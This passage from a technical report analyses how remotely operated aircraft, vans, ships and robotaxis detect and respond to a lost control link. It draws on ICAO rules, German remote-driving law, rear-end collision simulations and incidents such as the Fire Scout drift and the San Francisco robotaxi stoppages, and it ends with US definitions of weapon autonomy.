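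Individual availabilities were 90.19 per cent for the aviation radio, 97.37 per cent for cellular and 98.51 per cent for Starlink. If the links had failed independently, all three would have been down at once for about 0.004 per cent of the time, giving a combined availability of about 99.996 per cent. The measured figure was 99.98 per cent, which means roughly five times as much time without a link. Shared causes such as terrain could explain this, but so could short gaps while the system changed links. The evidence is thin, because 0.02 per cent of even ten hours of flying is only 7 seconds, and one or two breaks could account for the whole difference.

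Designers often combine different technologies to try to make an aircraft's links independent of each other. According to SpaceWar, Reliable Robotics, which is automating a Cessna cargo aircraft, uses Iridium satellites in low orbit and Viasat satellites in geostationary orbit. In a NASA conference paper on small drones, Jung and Nag advise against counting radios in the unlicensed industrial, scientific and medical bands as part of a redundant system. Wi-Fi and many other devices use the same bands, so interference is hard to predict. Jung and Nag also recommend monitoring the availability and quality of every service that a redundant system uses, because a backup that has failed unnoticed provides no redundancy.

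### The international aviation standard

The most developed rules for detecting a lost link come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, in Volume VI of Annex 10 to the convention that governs international civil flight. According to ICAO's *Introduction to the First Version of Annex 10, Volume VI* (2023), the organisation's council adopted the volume on 1 March 2021, and it has applied since 26 November 2026. A country can depart from a standard by notifying ICAO of the difference, so the rules may vary between countries.

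Countries implement the volume through their own rules. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), issued for consultation, transposes it directly, so it shows what the standard contains. *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024), from Sierra Leone's regulator, SLCAA, uses the same definitions.

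ICAO designed the volume's rules for a fairly small group of aircraft, those that are remotely piloted and join other traffic under instrument flight rules, as airliners do. An ICAO progress report in ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023) describes the aim as international civil flights by aircraft with a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design. Since 26 November 2026, that certificate has had to include the remote station and the C2 link. A small drone that surveys a local quarry without a type certificate is outside this framework, as is any road vehicle. The method is still useful for the van, because deciding when silence has lasted too long is the same problem.

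### From interruption to lost link

Volume VI defines three states.

| State | Condition | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The remote pilot can actively manage the flight safely and in time | An interruption |
| Lost link decision | An interruption has begun but has not outlasted the decision time | Recovery (back to nominal) or the end of the decision time (on to lost) |
| Lost link | The interruption has outlasted the decision time | An action by the remote pilot, once the link works again |

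The definition of an interruption includes complete silence, but also a link that is discontinuous, introduces too much delay or has inadequate integrity. If every message arrives intact but three seconds late, the aircraft may well be in the decision state even though the station's screens look normal.

The pilot must act deliberately to recover from the lost state. This seems sensible, since by then the aircraft is following a programmed procedure. If control returned automatically, an unstable link could switch control repeatedly between that procedure and a pilot who was not ready.

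Neither end can send a warning over a dead link, so each has to infer the failure when messages stop arriving. A common method is a heartbeat, a small message sent at regular intervals. Suppose the van and its remote station each send ten a second, and 1 per cent go missing at random. An alarm after every missing heartbeat would sound about six times a minute at each end. An alarm after three missing in a row would sound about once every 28 hours and still detect a real break within about 0.3 seconds. Real losses tend to come in groups, so these false alarms would be more frequent.

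Each heartbeat should also carry the number of the last one received from the other end. Without this, a driver with perfect video might not notice that commands had stopped reaching the van. Time stamps reveal messages that arrive regularly but late. Volume VI requires time stamps and a system for detecting a lost link, but leaves the detector's design to the manufacturer.

The volume also does not specify how long the link must work before an interruption counts as over. Suppose the decision time is 5 seconds and the link returns for a fifth of a second every 4 seconds. If each brief recovery resets the timer, the system never declares a lost link, although nobody could control an aircraft this way. A designer could require two seconds of good service before resetting the timer, or add up the seconds of bad service in the past half-minute.

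The pilot's role is not entirely clear either. Under Volume VI, the system or the pilot begins the lost state after the decision time. The ITU report also reproduces a 2023 draft of ICAO's operating rules, which would require the pilot to begin it in flight whenever they judge the link too poor to manage the aircraft safely. The draft requirement does not mention the decision time, so a pilot could read it as a duty to act sooner, which would be safer if the link were clearly getting worse.

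### Required, delivered and experienced quality

Many companies will rent their link from a communications provider, and may disagree with the provider about how well it works. Volume VI therefore distinguishes three descriptions of quality of service. The examples in the table are invented for the van.

| Quality of service | Whose statement it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The operating company's, to the provider | Network delay below 50 ms for 99% of packets and no break longer than 1 second |
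| Delivered | The provider's, to the operating company | 99% of packets arrived within 45 ms and the longest break was 0.8 seconds |
| Experienced | The remote pilot's or driver's | The picture froze twice at the same junction |

All three statements could be true at once, because the provider measures only its own network, which caused a small part of the delay in the Luxembourg research car. Experienced quality reflects belief rather than measurement, but it can reveal faults that the provider's instruments miss.

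The distinction also determines where an aircraft may fly. The coverage area is everywhere the aircraft can receive the link. The service area is the part of the coverage area where the delivered quality meets the required quality, and the aircraft and remote station must always stay inside the service area. Volume VI recommends drawing its boundary with a margin for the worst expected variation in signal strength. By this definition, many streets with a mobile signal would be outside the van's service area for remote driving but inside it for remote assistance.

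The company and the provider must also sign a service level agreement covering performance, service area, safety and security. One is required even if the company provides its own link. According to the draft rules in the ITU report, the country that oversees the company must approve the agreement, and the company must report every degradation that breaches it. The provider must give notice of planned outages and ensure that none affects an aircraft in flight. If service degrades unexpectedly, the provider must tell the company what has gone wrong and roughly how long it will last.

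Volume VI gives no numbers. It requires the link specification to be "commensurate" with safe operations, the required quality with the specification, and the delivered quality with the required quality. This makes clear what each party must provide and to whom, but a company could set the required quality too low and still meet every later requirement.

### Alerts and message priorities

The aircraft and the remote station must each have an automatic monitor that alerts the pilot if any of five things happens:

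- the aircraft, the station or the provider stops transmitting;
- the aircraft, the station or the provider stops receiving;
- the amount of information needed for safe control falls below a level set by the holder of the type certificate;
- an interruption occurs;
- the delivered quality falls below the required quality.

The monitor must also raise an alert if it fails itself. Otherwise a pilot could mistake a dead monitor for a healthy link.

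The last of the five conditions may be the most useful, because it can give a warning while the pilot still has control. If the delay on the van's link rises steadily as it approaches a crowded stadium, the driver can pull over before the picture freezes. The other conditions overlap, and a failed transmitter on the aircraft could set off all five alerts within a second. The volume doesn't rank the alerts, but it does require displays that minimise misunderstanding, so a good station would probably show one message about the likely cause.

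When a link has too little capacity for everything, it must send the most important messages first. The order in Volume VI is:

1. flight control and configuration of the aircraft;
2. urgent messages from the detect-and-avoid system, which helps the aircraft keep clear of other traffic;
3. air traffic control, including distress calls;
4. safety telemetry, including less urgent detect-and-avoid messages;
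5. other flight safety messages;
6. routine telemetry;
7. air traffic services other than control;
8. everything else.

Flight control takes priority even over a distress call, presumably because keeping the aircraft under control in an emergency matters more than reporting it. The link may carry only what the pilot needs to operate the aircraft safely and efficiently. Pictures for a paying customer must therefore be sent over another link.

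If the van has half a second of video waiting to leave at 20 Mb/s, a brake warning at the back of the queue arrives half a second late. With priority, the warning waits only for the packet already being sent, about 0.6 ms for a typical 1,500-byte packet. But priority inside the van does not help if the cellular network treats all the van's traffic like everyone else's.

### Changing links and changing stations

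Volume VI uses "switchover" for a change from one link or network to another, and "handover" for passing control from one remote station to another. The main danger in a handover is that the new station takes responsibility for an aircraft it cannot control. The accepting station must therefore confirm that its link meets the required quality before the handover begins. The procedure must include a report on the link quality the pilot has experienced, and the operations manual must set out the wording that the two stations use.

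The draft operating rules also require the system, in a contingency, to authenticate the accepting station before control passes to it. In a safe handover of the van, the new driver would receive live video, send a test command that moves nothing, see the acknowledgement and then accept control aloud. The first driver would remain in charge until then.

Switchovers are more frequent and harder to regulate. Before one occurs, the pilot must have enough information to confirm that the new link will meet the required quality. Volume VI recommends using the link with the highest delivered quality, but also switching as rarely as possible. If two links are about equally good, always using the better one would mean switching constantly. A reasonable compromise is to switch only when the other link has been clearly better for several seconds, or when the current one is failing.

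Automatic systems avoid part of this problem by using all their links at once. The equipment in the uAvionix trial sent every message over all available links, and the receiver selected the available link with the highest recent continuity. The selection ignored delay, so the receiver could choose a slow link over a faster one that had recently lost a few packets. uAvionix recommends adding delay to the selection, which would be essential for remote driving. It is unclear whether a receiver's choice between identical copies counts as a switchover under ICAO's rules. If it does, a pilot could hardly review each one in advance.

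### Logs and the 30-day record

Each remote station must keep a paper or electronic log from when the link is established until it ends. The log records every entry into the decision or lost state, with the time, the aircraft's position and, where practicable, the probable cause. It also records the link quality experienced, the reason for each switchover and any notable interference. The aircraft automatically logs the information available to it, which should help investigators when the two logs differ about an interruption.

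The aircraft and the controlling station must also record the messages that manage the link. The company must keep this record for at least 30 days after the flight, or longer if an accident or incident investigation needs it.

Records kept for thirty days are enough to investigate a known event, but they cover too little time to measure how often a rare one happens. To show with 95 per cent confidence that lost links occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours without one. An aircraft that flies 100 hours a month would take two and a half years to fly that many. Companies should therefore permanently keep at least the start time, length and place of every interruption, which would take very little storage.

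### Where the numbers come from

Much of the technical half of Volume VI was missing when Fiji issued its text. Four chapters, on fixed-satellite systems, C-band satellite systems, C-band ground systems and self-organising airborne networks, consist of the words "to be developed". So do the sections on acquiring and tracking signals, priority access, system interfaces and technical records. The procedures now apply, but a manufacturer cannot use them alone to design a radio that will work with another company's equipment.

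ICAO intends the figures to come from required C2 link performance (RLP), which resembles the system it already uses for messages between pilots and air traffic controllers. According to Pang and colleagues, the older system specifies a transaction time, availability, continuity and integrity, and names each standard after that time in seconds. A 10-second standard suits controllers who may have to separate aircraft quickly, while a 240-second one applies in oceanic airspace. RLP uses the same four measures for the C2 link. According to the ITU report, it also limits how long interference or poor signal conditions may interrupt the link, which addresses the weakness of a plain availability figure.

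Weber and Woerfel (2021), in *Draft Liaison statement to ITU informing on SARPs for RPAS C2 Links*, write that ICAO expected its experts to derive the performance needed for each of the pilot's tasks, in each phase of flight and type of airspace. The operating company would then turn these figures into the quality it requires from a provider. ICAO planned to include the details in a second package of standards due in 2023, but in July of that year it was still developing the concept. Fiji's 2025 text contains no values. For British operations that need an individual risk assessment, the civil aviation regulator, the UK CAA, instead expects the operating company to define the integrity and availability that each application needs.

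In the United States, the main source of requirements is the DO-377 series from RTCA, a standards organisation that works closely with the FAA. *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems Supporting Operations* (DO-377B, 2023), which follows editions from 2019 and 2021, describes realistic operations, assesses what could go wrong if the link fails in each, and derives performance requirements from the results. It does not apply to small drones flying under the FAA's Part 107 rules.

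DO-377B also does not fix how rigorously engineers must develop and check the equipment. RTCA argues that this depends on the aircraft's automation, its backup links, its kinetic energy and the number of people below. The argument is sound, but it leaves manufacturers without a set figure to build to.

Even the definitions of the basic measures, availability and continuity, are not settled. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) schedules a new edition, DO-377C, for December 2027, partly to address concerns about how DO-377B defines them. RTCA's *SC 228 Approved Minutes Plenary46* (2025) promises applicants a "clear & directly consumable methodology". Companies should state their definitions whenever they quote a continuity figure, because the expiry time alone can change it substantially.

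Separate standards cover the radios. RTCA has one for dedicated ground-based aviation links, and Warwick, in *UAS C2 Link Standard Anticipates BVLOS Rollout*, reports another for ultra-high-frequency equipment at 450 MHz. The standard closest to the van's needs, for commercial 4G and 5G networks, has taken longer. In March 2026 RTCA planned to publish it in September, and an FAA list (2026) showed it still in progress in June.

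### Choosing a decision time

A short decision time treats many harmless breaks as lost links. A long one leaves the vehicle moving without effective control. If interruptions last 2 seconds on average and are exponentially distributed, the share that outlast a decision time of T seconds is

P = e^(−T ÷ 2).

The table applies this to a single link with 99 per cent availability, which would have about 18 interruptions an hour.

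| Decision time | Interruptions that outlast it | Average time between lost links | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 61% | 5 minutes | 14 m |
| 2 s | 37% | 9 minutes | 28 m |
| 5 s | 8% | 41 minutes | 69 m |
| 10 s | 0.7% | 8 hours | 139 m |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 100 hours | 208 m |

A second link helps a great deal, but shared outages matter even more here than they did for availability. With a decision time of 5 seconds, the van would lose contact about once every 410 hours if the two links were independent, but about once every 7 hours if a tenth of outages were shared. Independent outages rarely overlap for long, because the overlap ends as soon as either link recovers, while a shared outage lasts until its common cause goes away.

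The exponential assumption is convenient but probably underestimates how many breaks are long. It implies that a link that has been silent for 5 seconds will return, on average, after another 2 seconds. Real links have different kinds of interruption, such as a few late packets or a building blocking the satellite signal. Suppose 95 per cent of breaks last 1 second on average and the other 5 per cent last 21 seconds on average. The average across all breaks is still 2 seconds, but 3 per cent outlast 10 seconds, more than four times the share in the table. Extending the decision time from 5 to 10 seconds would then avoid only about a third of lost links. A company should check the interruption lengths in its own logs, separated by place, before choosing a decision time.

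Volume VI does not prescribe a decision time, which must suit the operational and safety requirements of the airspace. Weber and Woerfel suggest that it might be much longer over an ocean than near a major airport. Some evidence supports tolerating long delays when an aircraft flies itself between instructions. Pang and colleagues describe a simulation by Bulusu and others of three merging streams of arriving aircraft, in which the risk of aircraft coming too close increased once responses took longer than 30 seconds. That result concerns instructions from air traffic control, so it is weak evidence of how long someone flying by hand could be without a link.

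The van's decision time depends on the job. If a remote driver may lose control for no more than 10 metres, the decision time is 0.72 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 10 km/h. At 50 km/h, even with two links that share only a tenth of their outages, the van would have a lost link about every 43 minutes, which is too often for a practical service.

Slowing down during the decision state would ease the problem. If the van begins to brake at 2 metres per second squared after 0.3 seconds of silence, it will have slowed by only about 12 km/h if the link returns after 2 seconds. If the link does not return, the van stops after about 52 metres, less than it would cover in 5 seconds at a steady 50 km/h. Frequent braking would annoy other drivers and could cause a rear-end collision, so this works best where interruptions are already rare. When the van is driving itself and does not need an assistant's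 help with a decision, it could reasonably wait much longer before braking, provided it can also stop safely without help.

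## Deciding what the machine does when the link is lost

Once the decision time has passed, the remote driver or pilot can no longer help, so the machine has to follow a plan its designers chose in advance. Civil systems have six main options.

| Response | What the machine needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The ability to do all of it alone, including avoiding others | The task later needs a human decision, or someone needs to call it off |
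| Hold position by hovering, circling or keeping station | Accurate position, spare energy and clear space | Energy runs low, or others need the space |
| Return to base | Accurate position, a stored route clear of obstacles and enough energy | The route crosses high ground or closed airspace, or the base has moved |
| Land at once | Knowledge of the ground below, or a stored list of landing sites | It is above people, roads or water |
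| Stop in place | Working brakes, and steering that holds the lane until it stops | Traffic is fast, or the place itself is dangerous |
| Reach a safer stopping place | All-round sensing, steering, lane changes and a choice of places | Its sensors or software are not good enough for the trip |

Designers often combine these responses. A delivery drone might hover for 30 seconds in case the link returns, then fly back to base. Suppose it is 8 km away with enough charge for 10 minutes of flight. At 60 km/h the return takes 8 minutes, but a headwind of 20 km/h makes it 12, and the drone would come down before reaching base. Before setting off, its software has to compare the energy left with the energy needed for the return, and it needs a list of nearer landing sites.

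The plan should also avoid relying on anything that could fail for the same reason as the link. Jamming that blocks the C2 link may also block satellite navigation, and a power cut that shuts down mobile masts can also put out the traffic lights.

For the example van, the choice depends on who is driving. If the van drives itself and a remote assistant only advises it, it can continue until it meets something it cannot handle alone. Germany's stricter 2021 law on self-driving vehicles requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition when it loses the connection to its technical supervisor. In this condition, the vehicle is stopped and stable, and it waits for help. This rule causes some unnecessary stops, but it prevents a van from continuing when nobody can call it back or answer a passenger.

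If a remote driver is steering when the link is lost, the van has to stop because nobody is driving it, and where it stops matters a great deal.

### Where stopping is safe

In a car park, stopping at once is nearly always right. At 10 km/h the van needs about a metre to stop, other drivers are moving slowly and expect sudden stops, and the worst likely result is a blocked aisle.

On a motorway, other drivers do not expect a stationary van. A lorry driver at 80 km/h who takes two seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 94 metres to stop. The driver can cover much of that distance before recognising that a vehicle far ahead is standing still rather than moving slowly. The hard shoulder is safer, but the van may have to change lanes to reach it, and to do that it must see and judge the traffic beside and behind it.

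A railway level crossing is worse still. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs almost 400 metres to stop, and its driver cannot steer round the van. If the link fails when the van is already on the tracks, driving straight on is safer than braking. A 6-metre van takes 3.2 seconds to clear a 12-metre crossing at 20 km/h, so it must be able to hold its course without the link for at least that long. The van should not enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side, and the same precaution suits tunnels, tram tracks and the exits of fire stations.

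### Braking with traffic behind

An immediate stop can cause a crash even on an ordinary city street. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its link and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. The human driver has no warning because a lost connection, unlike a red light or a pedestrian stepping into the road, can't be seen from outside the vehicle.

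The researchers took starting positions and speeds from drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They kept only pairs of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other, and used every video frame of each pair as a separate starting point, which gave about 186,000 scenarios. The vehicle in front braked at either 3.41 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well below the maximum, or half that rate.

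Two models represent the driver behind. The simple model brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared after a fixed reaction time. The other, the intelligent driver model, is a standard traffic simulation formula that adjusts braking to the gap and the difference in speed. The table shows the share of scenarios that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time | Firm stop, simple model | Firm stop, intelligent driver model | Gentler stop, simple model | Gentler stop, intelligent driver model |
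|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

A short calculation explains why gentler braking helps so much. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if the gap is at least

g = v × t,

where v is the speed and t the reaction time. At 50 km/h that is 13.9 metres for a reaction time of one second and 27.8 metres for two. If the vehicle in front brakes half as hard as the follower, and is still moving when their speeds match, the gap needed is only

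g = ½ × b × t²,

where b is the follower's braking rate. This gives 1.7 metres for one second and 6.8 metres for two.

Brettin and colleagues conclude that firm braking to a standstill is not a proper fallback in the situations they analysed. They argue that specifying it may be a design flaw under ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. They also point out that stopping this way is dangerous even when the vehicle is empty, because a lorry driver who runs into it can get hurt, the impact can push the vehicle onto the pavement, and a lorry that stops in time may be hit from behind.

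The direction of this result is convincing, but the percentages are much less certain. They depend heavily on reaction time, and the values of 2 and 2.5 seconds that the researchers cite from other work are meant to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical attentive driver should react faster. The scenarios are also not independent, because pairs of vehicles that stayed in view longer supplied more of them. One pair accounted for all 63 collisions with a firm stop and no reaction time. The results also count a light bump the same as a serious crash and do not include impact speeds.

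The following driver in these runs also never brakes harder than 3.41 metres per second squared, although many drivers would in an emergency. In an extra test, both vehicles braked at 6.5 metres per second squared, and with a reaction time of one second, 10 per cent of scenarios still ended in a collision. Harder braking by the follower does not help much if the vehicle in front also brakes harder.

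Even the lower figures are a problem if links fail often. Suppose the van loses its link every 43 minutes, as it would with its two networks and a decision time of 0.72 seconds. Suppose also that a fifth of the time it has a vehicle behind it whose driver takes one second to react. At the simple model's rates, firm stops would cause a rear-end collision about every 45 hours of driving, and gentler stops about every 320 hours. Neither is acceptable, so the van needs a better link as well as a better stop.

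### The price of a gentler stop

From 50 km/h, the van stops in 28 metres under firm braking and 57 metres under gentler braking. It may have no steering while it stops. If the wheels straighten on a gentle bend with a radius of 300 metres, the van drifts 1.3 metres from its path during the firm stop and 5.3 metres during the gentler one, enough to put it in the oncoming lane or on the pavement.

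Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a remedy called the free corridor. The remote station continuously shows the driver the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed, and the driver must keep that path clear. If the link does fail, the vehicle brakes along that path. At 50 km/h, with a decision time of 0.72 seconds, the corridor must be about 67 metres long for the gentler stop and 38 metres for the firm one.

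Brettin and colleagues doubt that a driver could always keep a long corridor clear among parked cars and roadworks, while a short corridor brings back the hard braking. A pedestrian hidden behind a van can also walk into a corridor that looked empty. These are good objections to using the corridor alone, but it still has an important advantage over a plain stop, because it makes the driver slow down before the link fails wherever there is no room to stop safely.

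Brettin and colleagues reject the automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems already in modern cars as fallbacks for a lost link. Emergency braking reduces the harm from an imminent collision but may not prevent it. Ordinary lane-keeping systems (Level 1 or Level 2 automation) need a human to supervise them and step in, and no such person is available after the link is lost. Brettin and colleagues say that continued steering and braking would require a system able to drive without supervision.

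This is awkward for remote driving companies, since one attraction of remote driving is that the vehicle does not need to drive itself. But a limited system may be enough. Following a mapped lane for 60 metres while slowing down is far easier than driving across a city, and a company could restrict its routes to streets where that is all the vehicle has to do if the link is lost. The company would still have to prove that the system can do this without a supervisor.

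### Germany's rules on a lost connection

The German remote driving ordinance in the Bundesgesetzblatt requires the vehicle itself to detect the loss of a data connection essential to remote driving, the failure of a system needed for driving, and the edge of its approved area. If the connection is lost or such a system fails, the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. At the edge of the area, the remote driver may bring it to that condition instead.

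The ordinance defines this condition as a standstill in the safest place possible, with the hazard lights on. The vehicle must take account of the traffic and keep its occupants, other road users and third parties as safe as possible. A critical break in the radio link or unauthorised access to the link must trigger the manoeuvre. Passengers and the remote driver each have an emergency button that also triggers it. The ordinance does not set a decision time, so the company decides when a break becomes critical.

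An early criticism of the draft rules of May 2024 appears in von Bodungen's *Teleoperated driving*, a Bird & Bird commentary. The draft apparently required a teleoperated vehicle only to come to a standstill after losing radio contact, whereas a self-driving vehicle had to minimise the risk as it stopped. The draft was not public at the time, and the commentary relied on comments from trade associations.

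The criticism was probably overstated. DVR's *Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024), a response from the German Road Safety Council, quotes a clause of the May draft that already used the term "minimal risk condition". BMDV's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), the transport ministry's revised draft from November, defined the term and included the safest possible place in the definition. The final text keeps that definition, so a vehicle breaks the rule if it stops where it is when it could have reached a safer place.

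The practical effect of this depends on what the vehicle can do. The final text lets the vehicle perform the manoeuvre with less automation than German law requires of highly automated vehicles. A company whose vehicle can only hold its lane and brake could argue that the lane is the safest place the vehicle can reach. The German insurers' association (GDV), in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften*, had asked for a system that could change lanes safely and stop as far to the right as possible, ideally on the hard shoulder. The ordinance does not expressly require this, although it allows remote driving on motorways at up to 80 km/h.

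Two other provisions partly make up for this. The fallback system must not be functionally identical to the emergency braking or lane-keeping system, so a company cannot relabel one of those. More importantly, before the state authority approves an operating area, someone must check the manoeuvre there under real conditions. A test on a fast road should quickly show whether stopping in the lane is acceptable there. The application must also list level crossings, but the ordinance does not say how a vehicle should behave if it loses its link on one.

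GDV also wanted companies to check and guarantee the connection throughout the area before each journey. The final text requires a working connection at the start, plus the coverage map in the application. This is more realistic because a company using public mobile networks cannot guarantee that the connection will still work ten minutes later.

In November 2024, BMDV proposed that the vehicle should detect a crash, bring itself to a minimal risk condition and automatically call for help. The final fallback rules leave this out. An independent emergency call would have been worth keeping, because a crash that destroys the antenna looks at first like any other lost link to the remote station.

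### Starting again

After a stop of this kind, the remote driver may resume only when someone has identified and removed the cause. This rule is sensible for a failed brake sensor but harder to apply to a lost radio link, which often returns by itself without a clear explanation. A van stopped under a bridge could wait a long time for someone to find the cause. The authority could reasonably accept a finding that the bridge blocks the signal, provided that the van can leave without passing through the same gap in coverage again.

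A person in the vehicle can also end the stop by taking over the driving. DVR wanted the ordinance to make clear that only the remote driver, a safety driver in the driver's seat or another authorised person may do this, not ordinary passengers. The final text keeps the original sentence without that limit. DVR's version was better, because passengers may not know why the vehicle stopped, and the fault may affect the brakes as well as the link.

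How quickly a company must clear the road is also in dispute. The rules require it to remove a self-driving vehicle at once when the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls for a practical interpretation in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. Nobody can remove a vehicle instantly, so some flexibility is needed. But a conventional car that breaks down usually has a driver who can push it aside or put out a warning triangle, while an empty van has nobody to do either. A fixed time limit, shorter on busy roads, would be clearer than "at once" and stricter than treating the van like any other breakdown.

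The ordinance should at least produce good records of these stops, because the duty to send the authority data on crashes and near misses also covers every broken radio link and every minimal risk manoeuvre. However, the data do not have to include the distance to the vehicle behind, which the authority would need to test the simulation results on real roads.

### Lost-link routes for aircraft

Most aircraft cannot stop in the air, but they have an advantage over road vehicles because air traffic controllers can move other traffic out of the way. The controllers must know what the aircraft will do, so before the flight the pilot programs a lost-link route that specifies the heights, the turning points, how long the aircraft will hold and where it will land. The pilot also has to update the route when a new clearance makes it unsafe.

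In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can set its transponder, the device that identifies it on radar, to code 7400. The pilot should also telephone the controllers, because the voice radio is often relayed through the aircraft and may have failed with the link. A useful call includes the aircraft's last known position and height, its programmed route, the time of its next turn and its remaining fuel.

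A delay before the first turn gives controllers time to clear the airspace the aircraft will enter next. An aircraft flying at 200 km/h that keeps to its cleared route for five minutes covers almost 17 km predictably. Turning for home immediately would save fuel but could surprise everyone nearby.

Small drones usually fly too low for controllers to separate them from other traffic, so their own behaviour matters more. The FAA's airworthiness criteria for the Matternet M2 delivery drone require it to respond to a lost link automatically and immediately by flying, circling, landing or ending the flight in a predetermined way. The manufacturer chooses the response and must describe it in the flight manual. The manual must also define the minimum link quality the pilot needs to control the drone, and the drone may not take off if the link is worse than that.

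In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The proposal covers drones up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres). Instead of obtaining a type certificate for each design, manufacturers would declare that it meets industry standards accepted by the FAA. Relying on standards suits lost-link behaviour reasonably well, since a drone over farmland and one over a city need different responses, but the quality of the rule then depends heavily on those standards.

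### The Fire Scout near Washington

An aircraft that loses its link may not follow its programmed route. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in southern Maryland. Its software should have returned it to the airfield, but it flew about 23 miles (37 km) to the north-north-west and entered restricted airspace near Washington. Operators switched to another ground station, restored the link and landed the helicopter safely. The Navy blamed a software fault.

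Two protections failed on the same flight. As with paired radio links, this is much more likely when both failures can have the same cause, for instance when the same software manages the link and the response to losing it. Faults in a fallback can also stay hidden for a long time because it rarely runs. The only convincing test is to cut the link in flight, somewhere safe, and see what the machine does.

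A lost-link route can even mislead controllers in such a case, because they will clear the airspace where the aircraft is supposed to go. They need to watch its actual track and have a second plan in case it leaves the route. A boundary monitor running on a separate computer could also detect the departure and trigger a landing. Over a populated area, though, a forced landing may be more dangerous than letting the aircraft fly on while the crew tries another ground station, which is how the Fire Scout incident ended.

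### Ships

A ship that loses its link usually has more time than a car, but it cannot simply stop. A large ship may need a kilometre or more to lose its speed, and without power it drifts. A current of 2 knots carries it 11 km in three hours. Anchoring works only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed is clear of cables. Keeping station under power requires working engines and accurate position sensing. In a busy channel, the ship may do better to continue to open water, provided that it can detect and avoid other vessels by itself.

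The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. In drafts of the code, a "fallback state" is a planned condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its design limits. The drafts do not prescribe one state for all ships, which is sensible because drifting may be harmless in mid-ocean but disastrous near a harbour wall.

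### Driverless cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. By Waymo's account, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. There were so many requests at once that responses were delayed, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

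Most of these cars had apparently not lost their link, but the remote staff could not keep up with the requests. For a car waiting at a junction, a late answer has much the same effect as a dead link, so the car needs a fallback for both. Waiting for a reply amounts to stopping in place, and a junction is one of the worst places to stop. A time limit would help. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, the car could cross when its own sensors showed a clear gap, or turn into a side street and park. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

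A case from 2022 was closer to a pure connection failure. *Wired* reported that over about 90 minutes, nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco lost contact with a company server and stopped. Each car may have stopped as its designers intended, but together they blocked streets across the city, and clearing them took far more people than clearing a single breakdown would. If five crews each need 20 minutes per car, clearing 60 cars takes four hours.

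Approval rules can easily leave out this kind of failure because they tend to cover vehicles one at a time. In Germany, the state authority must disregard problems with an operating area that arise only from force majeure or in exceptional circumstances. A company could argue that a citywide power cut is such a case. The authority might then approve an area without considering what happens when every vehicle in it loses its link at once, which is when emergency services are most likely to need clear roads.

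## Military requirements for links to weapons and unmanned platforms

Designers of a civil drone or vehicle must decide where it should go or stop if it loses its link. Designers of an armed machine must also decide whether it may still attack, and which targets. The best-known public rules on this are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it under the same number.

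The directive applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including those on remotely piloted aircraft. It excludes unarmed platforms, mines and manually guided munitions. It gives no figures for delay, availability or decision time. It mainly covers who selects the target, which determines whether a weapon needs a link.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

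A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may search for possible targets, track them, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the likelihood that the missile's sensor will find only the selected target when it switches on.

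Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these systems are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let a person end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A typical example is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it.

People often describe the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon as "in the loop", the supervisor of an autonomous one as "on the loop", and everyone else as "out of the loop". There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American categories depend mainly on the operator's role, so a crude weapon can be classed as autonomous when a very sophisticated one is only semi-autonomous.

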